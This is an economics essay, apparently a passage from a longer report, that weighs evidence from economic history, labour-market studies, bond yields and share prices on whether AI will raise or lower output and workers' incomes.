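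Whether AI lowers inflation depends partly on what the central bank does, even if AI raises productivity as much as its promoters hope. When the Fed held its rate constant in Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model, inflation jumped higher at the start and stayed above target even after productivity had improved. Higher productivity raises the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down, so an unchanged rate stimulates the economy more and more.

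In another simulation, the gains expected from AI never arrive. The first three quarters look the same as in the successful case because nobody yet knows that the good news is false. In the fourth quarter people revise their expectations, and growth in output and investment drops sharply. Inflation stays high because spending rose but capacity did not, and the Fed keeps rates above normal despite the weak economy. Rising inflation during an AI investment boom therefore does not help a forecaster tell which outcome will follow. AI could also hurt output for some years in this way without anyone losing control of it.

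The one-year wait in the simulation is short compared with the decade or more that Moll and Imas have in mind. A longer wait would probably spread the early spending over more years and leave more time for people to discover that the gains are smaller than they thought. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also note that they treat productivity as independent of interest rates. If AI raises productivity only as firms invest in it, a central bank that raises rates to contain the early inflation may also delay the gains that would have brought inflation down.

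## What past technologies and current data show

British workers waited decades for the Industrial Revolution to raise their pay, and historians still argue about how long. Past technologies are the only completed cases a forecaster can study. The data on AI cover about four years, in which AI has done only a percent or two of the economy's work.

### The British wage lag

The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. Over the 120 years, output per worker multiplied by about 2.8 and real wages by about 2.5, so workers eventually got most of the gain, but only after the people who entered the mills in 1780 had died.

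In 1983, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson made a more optimistic estimate, that manual workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, which would shorten the lag to about 40 years. Charles Feinstein answered in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark's 2005 figures for building workers are more optimistic than Feinstein's. Most of the dispute is about the cost of living, because historians know more about what workers earned than about what they paid for rent, bread and clothing.

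Allen attributes the pause to a slow supply of capital. Savers could not fund the new machines quickly, so profits rose and wages stalled until investment caught up. In Korinek and colleagues' model, how quickly capital is supplied also determines whether wages rise or fall. Companies can raise capital much faster today, so the lag could be much shorter this time, though probably not zero.

Flat wages before 1840 also do not prove that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on wages. England's population more than doubled between 1780 and 1840, and in earlier centuries growth on that scale had pushed wages down. Britain also fought France for most of 1793 to 1815, and tariffs kept grain expensive. The Industrial Revolution may have raised the average wage all along, compared with a Britain that had the same population and no factories. Its effect was plainly negative for handloom weavers,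 whose earnings fell by more than half as power looms spread.

### Electricity and computers

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not pass half until about 1920. Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners had arranged their buildings around one steam engine, which turned overhead shafts that drove every machine. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved a little fuel. Owners saved much more when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order the work required, but they often waited to do this until the old building wore out. Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by about 5% a year in the 1920s, much faster than in the decades before. Factory wages rose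 during the 1920s, but factories employed about as many people in 1929 as in 1919.

Computers took less time to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, then slowed to about its earlier rate. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2000) credited information technology with about two thirds of the speed-up in the late 1990s. The stock market crash of 2000 ruined many investors in internet companies, but productivity kept growing quickly for several years afterwards. A collapse in AI share prices would therefore be weak evidence that AI's effect on output is negative.

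These cases support a positive long-run effect on output and the average wage, after a lag of one to six decades. But they are a biased sample. Historians study electricity and computers as general-purpose technologies because they succeeded, and few people write about technologies that were expected to transform the economy and did not. A forecaster who chooses electricity as the comparison for AI is therefore largely assuming that AI will have a similar effect.

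### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why measured productivity can fall before it rises. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to retrain staff, redesign its procedures and clean up its data. These changes are an investment, since they raise output for years. But statisticians count the hours staff spend on them as an input and mostly don't count the results as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are making the changes. Later it is too high, because firms are using assets that the statistics mostly left out.

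Take an economy of 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For three years, four of them work on reorganising their firms around AI. In year 4 they go back to making goods, and the reorganised firms produce 5% more.

| | Goods produced | Unrecorded investment | Measured effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 0 | – |
| Years 1–3 | 96 | 4 | −4% |
| Year 4 onwards | 105 | 0 | +5% |

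Measured productivity falls by 4% in the first year and rises by 9.4% in year 4 (from 96 to 105), though AI has raised output by only 5% overall. A forecaster judging the sign from the first three years of data would get it wrong. The loss is more than an accounting error, because people have 12 fewer units to consume over those three years and don't make up the loss until year 6.

The J-curve argument is dangerous because people can use it to excuse any disappointing number. If the reorganisation had been a waste of time, the first three years would look the same. A useful test is whether firms that invested early pull ahead of similar firms that did not. However, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson did find a large effect for earlier technology. When they corrected for the unrecorded investments that went with computer hardware and software, US TFP was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the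 official measure.

AI may now be at the bottom of such a curve. In a Banque de France survey of firms with 20 or more employees, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that two thirds used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), and that 31% of the users had already seen productivity gains. So most users had paid for AI without yet noticing a return. This pattern fits both an early J-curve and a technology that does not help most firms much.

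### Jobs since ChatGPT

Studies of AI and employment appear to contradict each other, but they disagree less about the facts than about the cause.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers have no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew about 6%.

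The 19% gap can include young people who moved to other jobs, so it doesn't measure the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed. Suppose that 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and that AI causes five to move from the first group to the second. Exposed employment is then 95 and other employment 105, a gap of nearly 10%, although total employment is unchanged. Something like this may have happened in the payroll data, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%.

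Employers caused the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by laying off more of them. The drop is larger in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace a task than in those where they use it for help, which is the best evidence in the study that AI is responsible. The study's worst weakness is that the size of the drop depends heavily on whether education is controlled for. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9% relative to the least exposed fifth. The estimate falls to 9.1% with a control for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8.0% with further controls for interest rates and remote work. That last estimate has a standard error of 5.7 points, so it could be zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that graduate hiring may have slumped for other reasons, or that education may be the channel through which AI works, since AI is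 good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) object that the timing is wrong. Vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and fell sharply for the rest of that year. They argue that employment dropped later because firms had already stopped replacing people who left. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, but reply that by November 2022 exposed occupations had only returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs, and that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. A hiring freeze in 2022 explains the start of the gap well but its growth between 2025 and 2026 poorly, so AI probably accounts for some of the recent widening.

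*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. It compared changes in pay and hours for chatbot users with changes for similar workers who did not use chatbots. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the difference was close to zero, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

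The two studies would give different answers even if both were done perfectly, because they compare different things. Comparing occupations picks up anything else that hit office jobs after 2022, such as higher interest rates. A comparison between firms misses any effect of AI on firms that don't use it. For example, a software company that hasn't adopted AI may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year, or because its customers now use AI to write their own programs. The Danish records also end in December 2024, while the US records run for another 18 months, during which AI improved a great deal. The Danish result is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on pay and hours by 2024, but much weaker evidence about 2026.

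French evidence falls between the two. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that firms' permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026) put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people are also leaving their jobs, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms. Fewer departures leave fewer vacancies, so young people can find it harder to get hired even if no job disappears. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and linked it to remote work, arguing that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. In the US data, controlling for remote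 work reduces the gap only from 17.9% to 15.2%.

Canadian economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs. Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette of Statistics Canada found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) that employment generally grew up to December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people under 30, but also for people without a degree, whereas a drop caused by AI should mostly have hit graduates. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes that Mehdi and Frenette found it difficult to separate AI from other trends. A later Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, also found that AI explains little of that decline. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians' job prospects, attributes part of the decline to a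 sharp fall in vacancies for cashiers, shelf stockers and other entry-level staff, whose work chatbots can't do.

Researchers at the Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people have had a harder time getting jobs in highly exposed occupations, while people in exposed and unexposed jobs lose or leave them at about the same rate. The Logic reported that the estimated gap between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, and that the researchers did not attribute all of it to AI. Both Canadian findings can be true, since employment can grow in an occupation that has become harder to enter.

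None of these studies measures the effect on total employment. They compare one group with another, so any effect AI has on everyone, such as higher spending by people whose work has become more productive, cancels out. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that some firms cite AI to justify redundancies they are making for other reasons.

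The evidence on pay is more favourable. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in highly exposed US occupations after ChatGPT appeared. Part of such a rise may come from changes in who is employed. If a team has four senior staff on $100,000 and two juniors on $50,000, average pay is about $83,000. If the juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $100,000 without anyone getting a raise. France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), also found mixed results in computer programming, where employment has fallen over the past two years while the value of output has risen in both France and the United States.

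### The latest US figures

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25, which Axios covered in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), put output per hour 2.1% above its level a year earlier, which is about the average since 1947. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026), and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. (This measure leaves out the self-employed, so it isn't comparable with the 60% labour share in Korinek and colleagues' model.)

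Each of these numbers has causes other than AI, and nobody can observe what it would have been without AI, so they don't prove that AI is raising growth or cutting labour's share.

Much of AI's contribution to growth so far is spending on AI rather than output from it. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary on the Federal Reserve's plans to study AI, estimated that investment in computers, software and research added about one percentage point to growth by early 2026, just short of the 1999 peak. That total includes much spending unrelated to AI. Many of the chips are imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP, and some of the money would have gone into other projects without AI. Growth in output per hour picked up after 2023, but this happened before the investment boom, so the new data centres can't have caused it. The labour share has been drifting down since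 about 2000, long before modern chatbots were available.

A small effect would also be very hard to detect. Annual US productivity growth has typically varied by about 1.5 percentage points around its average. Statisticians usually want an effect to be at least twice its standard error, and the standard error of an average over n years is 1.5 divided by the square root of n. The table shows roughly how long detection would take if nothing else about the economy changed.

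| Points AI adds to annual productivity growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 |

Total productivity figures could therefore confirm a very large effect within a year or two, but they will never confirm a small one in time to be useful. Growth of 2.1% looks normal, which is evidence against a very large effect today but almost no evidence about the sign of a small one.

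### From limited AI to a singularity

If better data eventually proved that AI has raised output and wages a little, a forecaster might infer that much more capable AI will raise them a lot. This assumes that the relationship stays the same as AI improves, so that ten times as much automation has ten times the effect, or at least an effect in the same direction.

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios can test forecasts that scale up AI's effects in proportion to the work it does, because the correct answer within the model is known. AI does 4% of the economy's work in the modest scenario (20% of tasks, 20% of the time) and 30% in the extreme one, or 7.5 times as much. GDP is 1.6% above its no-AI path in the modest scenario, so scaling up gives a forecast gain of 12% in the extreme one. The gain in the model is 32%, so the forecast has the right sign but is far too low. Cognitive wages are 0.4%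 higher in the modest scenario, which scales up to a gain of 3%. In the model's extreme scenario they fall by 11.5%, so the forecast has the wrong sign.

Horses went through the same reversal. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, as railways spread, because people and goods still needed horses to get to and from the station. An economist in 1900 with sixty years of data could have concluded that mechanical transport was good for horses. Then engines became able to do the short trips too, and the population fell from a peak of about 26 million to 3 million by 1960. People differ from horses in important ways, since they can own the machines and vote on taxes. But the example shows that a long positive record can end once a machine can do the rest of the job.

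The best argument for extrapolating from past technologies to AI is that people have predicted mass unemployment from machines for two centuries and have been wrong every time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this record to the generality of human ability, which let people learn new kinds of work when machines took over old ones. So the record is good evidence about AI that leaves people plenty of work they do better or more cheaply than machines, but poor evidence about AI that can also learn the new work.

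Small positive effects today refute neither the optimists nor the pessimists, because both expected them. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to "very advanced AI will make people richer" and 20% to "it will end in disaster". Modest gains in 2026 were 90% likely if the first is true and perhaps 85% likely if the second is, since a disaster that requires far more capable AI would not have happened yet. After seeing them, the forecaster should raise the 80% to 80.9%. Small negative effects would change the forecast about as little, since a J-curve could produce them on the way to very large gains.

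Current data are more useful for estimating the parts of a forecast than the whole. These parts include how quickly hospitals and law firms adopt new tools, whether employers use AI to replace staff or to help them, and how fast builders can supply power and chips, all of which will still matter when AI is more capable.

### What to watch

Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave forecasts for 2030 under slow and rapid AI progress, and two of their median answers differ by a factor of about three.

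| US outcome in 2030 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours assisted by AI | 8.0% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of electricity use | 2.3% | 7.4% |

Money and Banking recommends watching both AI-assisted work hours and electricity use, since economists in the survey expected unemployment to be similar in all the scenarios. It cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of US work hours in late 2024. Starting from 3%, steady growth to 24.2% would take the share to about 6% in late 2026 and 12% in late 2028, while steady growth to 8.0% would take it to about 4% and then 6%. The 2026 figures are too close to tell apart, given how wide the 2024 estimate was, but the 2028 figures are not. AI-assisted hours could therefore start to separate slow progress from rapid progress by about 2028. Electricity use is less reliable, because utilities meter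 data centres rather than AI, and more efficient chips could do more work with the same power.

The share of workers who use AI can't be compared with the share of work hours spent using it. Liang (2026), in *How AI is changing the workplace*, reported that 35.9% of Canadian workers had used generative AI for work in the year before March 2026. A worker who asked a chatbot one question in those twelve months counts towards that figure as much as one who used one all day, every workday.

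Both indicators measure the pace of AI, not the sign of its effect. AI could assist a quarter of all work hours whether wages were 10% higher or 10% lower than they would have been without it. To learn about the sign, a forecaster needs to know how incomes are changing where adoption is highest, such as in professional, scientific and technical services. In the Canadian survey, 65.6% of workers in that sector used AI, compared with 16.3% in accommodation and food services.

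| Data from industries and regions with high adoption | If AI is helping workers | If AI is harming workers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of the same people over time | Keeps up with pay elsewhere | Falls behind |
| Total pay in an occupation (pay times hours) | Rises, even if some tasks disappear | Falls, even if average pay rises |
| Layoffs of experienced staff | No higher than elsewhere | Higher than elsewhere |
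| Pay in the next job after a layoff | Close to the old pay | Much lower |
| Median household income | Rises about as fast as output | Stalls while output rises |

Tracking the same people over time avoids the distortion that occurs when firms stop hiring juniors, and median income is a better measure than average income because large gains to a few shareholders don't affect it. Up to mid-2026, the harm found in most of these studies was that young people were not hired. A rise in layoffs of experienced staff in exposed occupations would be the clearest early sign that AI had begun to displace people who already have careers.

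Prices help show who gets the gains from AI. If AI makes legal work cheaper to produce and law firms compete, fees should fall and clients should buy more. If fees stay the same while costs drop, the firms' owners are keeping the savings. Money and Banking suggests tracking prices and quantities together because AI is mainly adding to demand when both rise, and adding to what the economy can produce when quantities rise and prices fall.

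Like the job studies, these comparisons all show only how high-adoption groups fare relative to others, not AI's total effect. Comparing actual median income with forecasts that economists published before ChatGPT gives a rough check on the total. The pandemic, tariffs and changes in immigration would distort this comparison, so a gap of a percent or two would not be evidence either way. If median income in 2030 were 10% below those forecasts while GDP was 10% above them, the most likely explanation would be that AI had hurt the typical household.

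## What financial markets reveal

Unlike most people who answer surveys about AI, investors lose money when their expectations are wrong and can revise prices every trading day. The value of a bond that pays out in thirty years also depends on the state of the economy then, so its price could contain information about advanced AI long before productivity statistics do.

But a bond's price reflects only how much investors value money at a future date. They may value it less because they expect to be rich by then or to have died. A change in price shows only how expectations have shifted. If investors thought AI would add three percentage points to annual growth and now think it will add two, prices move as they would on bad news, even though investors still expect AI to raise growth.

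### Why abundance and extinction raise the same interest rate

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied this reasoning to real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save for that time, so borrowers must offer them a higher rate. Economists express this in the Ramsey rule:

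r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is time preference (the return people want just for waiting), and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Gamma (γ) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and γ at 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries are used to, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

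The risk of extinction enters the formula as extra time preference, because people save less for a year they may not live to see. If the chance of extinction is 5% a year and growth is 1%, the real rate is 1 + 5 + 1, or 7%. The real rate is also 7% if there is no chance of extinction and growth is 6%.

Investors are unlikely to be certain of either outcome, so the table shows the rate on a ten-year bond when they give one outcome a 10% chance, with the same ρ and gamma.

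| What investors expect over ten years | Real rate on a ten-year bond |
|---|---|
| 1% growth a year, for certain | 2.0% |
| 90% chance of 1% growth, 10% chance of 30% growth | 3.0% |
| 90% chance of 1% growth, 10% chance of extinction | 3.1% |

A forecaster who saw the rate rise from 2% to 3% could not tell which of the last two rows described the cause. It might be neither, since government deficits and central bank policy can easily move real rates by a percentage point.

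Milder bad news lowers the real rate instead. If investors expected consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the rate would fall to zero. Uncertainty also lowers it, because people save more when they are afraid of being poor. If growth rates follow a bell curve, the formula subtracts half of gamma squared times their variance. With a gamma of 4, a standard deviation of about 3.5 points lowers the rate by one percentage point. Real rates are therefore highest when investors expect the best or worst futures, and low when they expect disappointing or frightening ones in between.

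Chow and colleagues list some exceptions. If people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, or if AI keeps inventing new goods that people want, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich everyone gets. Abundance then does not change the real interest rate, but extinction risk still raises it, so a very high rate would be a much worse sign.

Their evidence that growth expectations raise rates comes mainly from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Forecasts from 89 countries show a similar pattern. However, the British data, the longest of the four, begin in 1985 and so contain fewer than four separate decades. No country in the data has had growth close to 30%.

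Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a January 2023 post. They noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

The second possibility matters more for extinction than for growth. An investor who expects a boom can bet against bonds and profit when rates rise, but one who expects extinction can profit only if other people become frightened first, and otherwise can gain only by spending their savings early. A few well-informed pessimists therefore can't move bond prices much, and rates will rise only if many ordinary savers stop saving. The single-digit yields on long-term US bonds are good evidence that investors as a group don't expect 30% growth soon, but weak evidence that the risk of extinction is small.

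### Bond yields around model releases

Interest rates have many causes, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how bond yields change when news about AI arrives. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it to maturity, and it falls when the bond's price rises. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, US Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall began before the release, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks.

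To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields moved around them. Within 15 trading days of a release, the actual fall had a p-value of 0.04, corrected for testing many maturities, which means there was roughly a 4% chance of a change this large if releases had no effect. Within 30 trading days, the p-value was 0.13, too high to rule out chance. A second test, which allows for labs timing their releases in response to one another, gave weaker results.

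They also divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 where it moved closer, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.04 for the two windows. The fall remained after they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. One of the dates, March 14, 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Leaving out any single date made little difference, but leaving out some combinations of two or three removed the statistical significance.

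Yields fell on good news about AI, but Chow and colleagues' argument implies that they should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. The 2025 version of the study concluded that investors had lowered their growth expectations, the probability they gave to extreme outcomes, or both. A Marginal Revolution blog post about it, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), answered "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude instead that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the prices of assets unrelated to AI companies. It is still unclear what investors think AI will do.

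Taken literally, the standard model gives implausible answers. With a gamma of 2, it implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points, which would eliminate most of normal growth. If the releases instead lowered the annual chance investors gave to extinction or the end of scarcity, that chance fell by 0.098 points per release, or 2.93 points in total. It would then have to have been at least 2.93% before almost anyone had used a chatbot.

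Andrews and Farboodi tested part of this by comparing ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds that mature on the same date. Both are worthless to their holders if they are dead or already have everything they want. A change in the chance of either future should therefore alter both prices in the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. Around the releases, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones at long maturities, so something else must have changed too, perhaps expected inflation, though the change in the ratio was only marginally significant.

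Several economists have since argued that yields can fall even when investors expect AI to raise output.

- Caleb Maresca's explanation is about who gets the gains. If AI enriches people who own risky assets and threatens the wages of everyone else, the latter will want safe bonds. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate in Maresca's model falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.
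- Ricardo Caballero points out that rich households save more of what they gain, so an AI boom that mainly enriches them creates a glut of savings and pushes rates down.
- Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes government debt safer, because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of US government debt. The gain depends on Congress not giving the money away in tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

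The same fall in yields therefore has very different meanings for the sign, depending on its cause.

| Why yields fell on good AI news | Change in expected output | Change in typical household's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect slower growth | Down | Down |
| Extinction looks less likely | Little change if people survive | Up |
| An end to scarcity looks less likely | Down | Down |
| Gains go to owners, and others fear for their wages (Maresca) | Up | Down |
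| Rich households save their gains (Caballero) | Up | Up or little change |
| Government finances improve (Kung and colleagues) | Up | Probably up |

The evidence narrows the choice only a little. If US government debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found that its price hardly moved around the releases. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. This fits Maresca's explanation, since open models should spread the gains more widely, though it is hardly proof. Maresca's explanation also seems more believable than one in which investors keep responding to faster AI progress by expecting slower economic growth.

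None of the explanations accounts for why yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really bad news. The probability on a broader Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 points around the disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

### Why expensive AI shares need not be good news

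Share prices are harder to interpret than bond prices because faster growth raises both expected profits and the interest rate used to discount them. If dividends grow at a rate g forever and investors discount them at a rate r, a share is worth its dividend divided by r − g. In the Ramsey rule with a gamma of 1, r is 2% when growth is 1% and 31% when growth is 30%, so the share costs 100 times its dividend in both cases. With a gamma of 2, the same jump in growth cuts the price from 50 times the dividend to about 3 times. Explosive growth could therefore crash the stock market, while the risk of extinction lowers share prices at any gamma.

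AI companies can still do well relative to other companies. The obvious explanation for their high share prices is that investors expect large profits, but Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, offers a less cheerful one. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly the whole paper from an outline, and warns in the preface that one proposition, about households blocking AI development, is wrong as stated. The share prices do not depend on it.)

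In Chen's model, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Most of the gain goes to founders and early investors, whose stakes the household can't buy. Listed AI companies also gain, and their share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Their stock therefore pays out most when the household is poorer. With risk aversion (gamma) of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household as before, so households buy the stock partly as insurance against a singularity.

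| Chance of a singularity each year | Price of AI shares (multiple of dividends) | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, and a fifth of singularities cause extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In the model, a 1% chance of a singularity each year makes AI shares cost twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. If the household kept its share of consumption, Chen's formula would give a premium of only about 4%. Most of the premium therefore reflects the household's loss of consumption share in a singularity, even though total output rises. Extinction risk lowers the premium because nobody would be alive to receive the payoff from AI shares.

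The model shows that AI shares can be expensive even if most households lose, but it doesn't show that real investors buy them because they expect that loss. Many may expect large profits instead. Both explanations predict that AI shares should rise on good news about AI, yet Andrews and Farboodi found that neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500 moved much around AI model releases. Perhaps investors had already priced in those releases, or the effects on profits and discount rates cancelled out.

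Share prices of companies that AI might replace are no easier to interpret. In early 2026, software companies' shares were a third below their recent peak, and IBM's fell 13% on February 23. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* attributes these falls to investors' fear that AI would work too well. Lower profits for software companies may mean cheaper software for everyone else. When the centre asked a panel of finance experts whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the value of firms with many white-collar staff, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed and 29% disagreed, weighted by confidence.

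### Two routes to a recession

AI could also cause a recession in the next few years, either by failing or by succeeding, whatever its long-run economic effect.

If AI disappoints, investment collapses. In the third quarter of 2025, the largest US technology firms spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations for the first time, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Simone Lenzu, New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2026). They raised over $100 billion of new debt to cover the gap. *Macroeconomic Consequences of AI* (Moody's Analytics, 2026) credited AI with 0.5 percentage points of its 2.6% US growth forecast for 2026. Investment accounted for 0.22 points and spending by people whose shares had risen in value for 0.28, and a crash would reverse both.

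If AI succeeds quickly, workers could lose their jobs faster than they find new ones, and spending would fall. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, described this in a scenario that went viral in February 2026, in which output soars on paper but little of the money reaches consumers. Suppose 100 of income moves from workers who spend 90% of it to owners who spend 40%. Consumer spending drops by 50. Total demand holds up only if someone invests the extra 50 of savings, so the economy is most at risk if companies stop building data centres while they are laying people off. *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (Axios, 2026) gives two objections, that companies can't cut jobs so quickly and that the US government would respond aggressively to rising unemployment. Both are good reasons to expect a milder slump than the one Citrini describes, but a slump would still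 be possible.

Moody's gave the first route a 25% chance and the second 15% or 20% (its slides contain both figures), for a total chance of an AI recession of 40–45%. *Top economist says companies are close to a ‘Cortés moment’ on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the same scenarios, with 40% on a smooth expansion led by AI and 15% on a boom like that of the 1990s. No AI recession had shown up in the growth figures by autumn 2026, which is mild evidence against Moody's estimate.

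Economists also disagree about how dangerous a crash would be. Moody's expected a 25% fall in share prices to accompany a short, shallow recession. In a scenario from S&P Global (2025), the S&P 500 falls by more than half and the US loses over 2.5 million jobs but avoids a recession. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, sees little sign so far that the boom's financing is fragile enough to matter for the whole economy. Servaas Storm, who expects the boom to end badly, cites a survey in which about 80% of firms using AI reported no measurable effect on productivity or employment over three years.

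The routes can also combine. Companies have often automated more during recessions, so a burst bubble could speed up the replacement of workers, as NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) warns. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the start of a recession alone whether AI has failed.

### The autumn 2026 sell-off

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but a small change in expectations can cause a sharp fall. In the formula for share prices above, if r − g is 2%, a rise to 2.3% cuts the price by about 13%, and a rise to 2.7% cuts it by about 26%. Investors could have become slightly less hopeful about profits, or slightly more nervous about debt, while still expecting AI to raise output a great deal.

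The sell-off is more informative about the next year or two. Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to fund data centres and leave shareholders with less to spend. According to Moody's, the seven largest technology companies make up over a third of the most common funds in US retirement accounts, so the losses extend far beyond professional investors. If corporate bond yields also rise relative to Treasury yields and AI companies cut their investment plans, AI's effect on output could turn negative for a while.

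AI shares could fall because of good news for workers. In Chen's model, their price drops if the government promises to compensate displaced households, because households then have less need for the shares as insurance.

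## What experts forecast when asked

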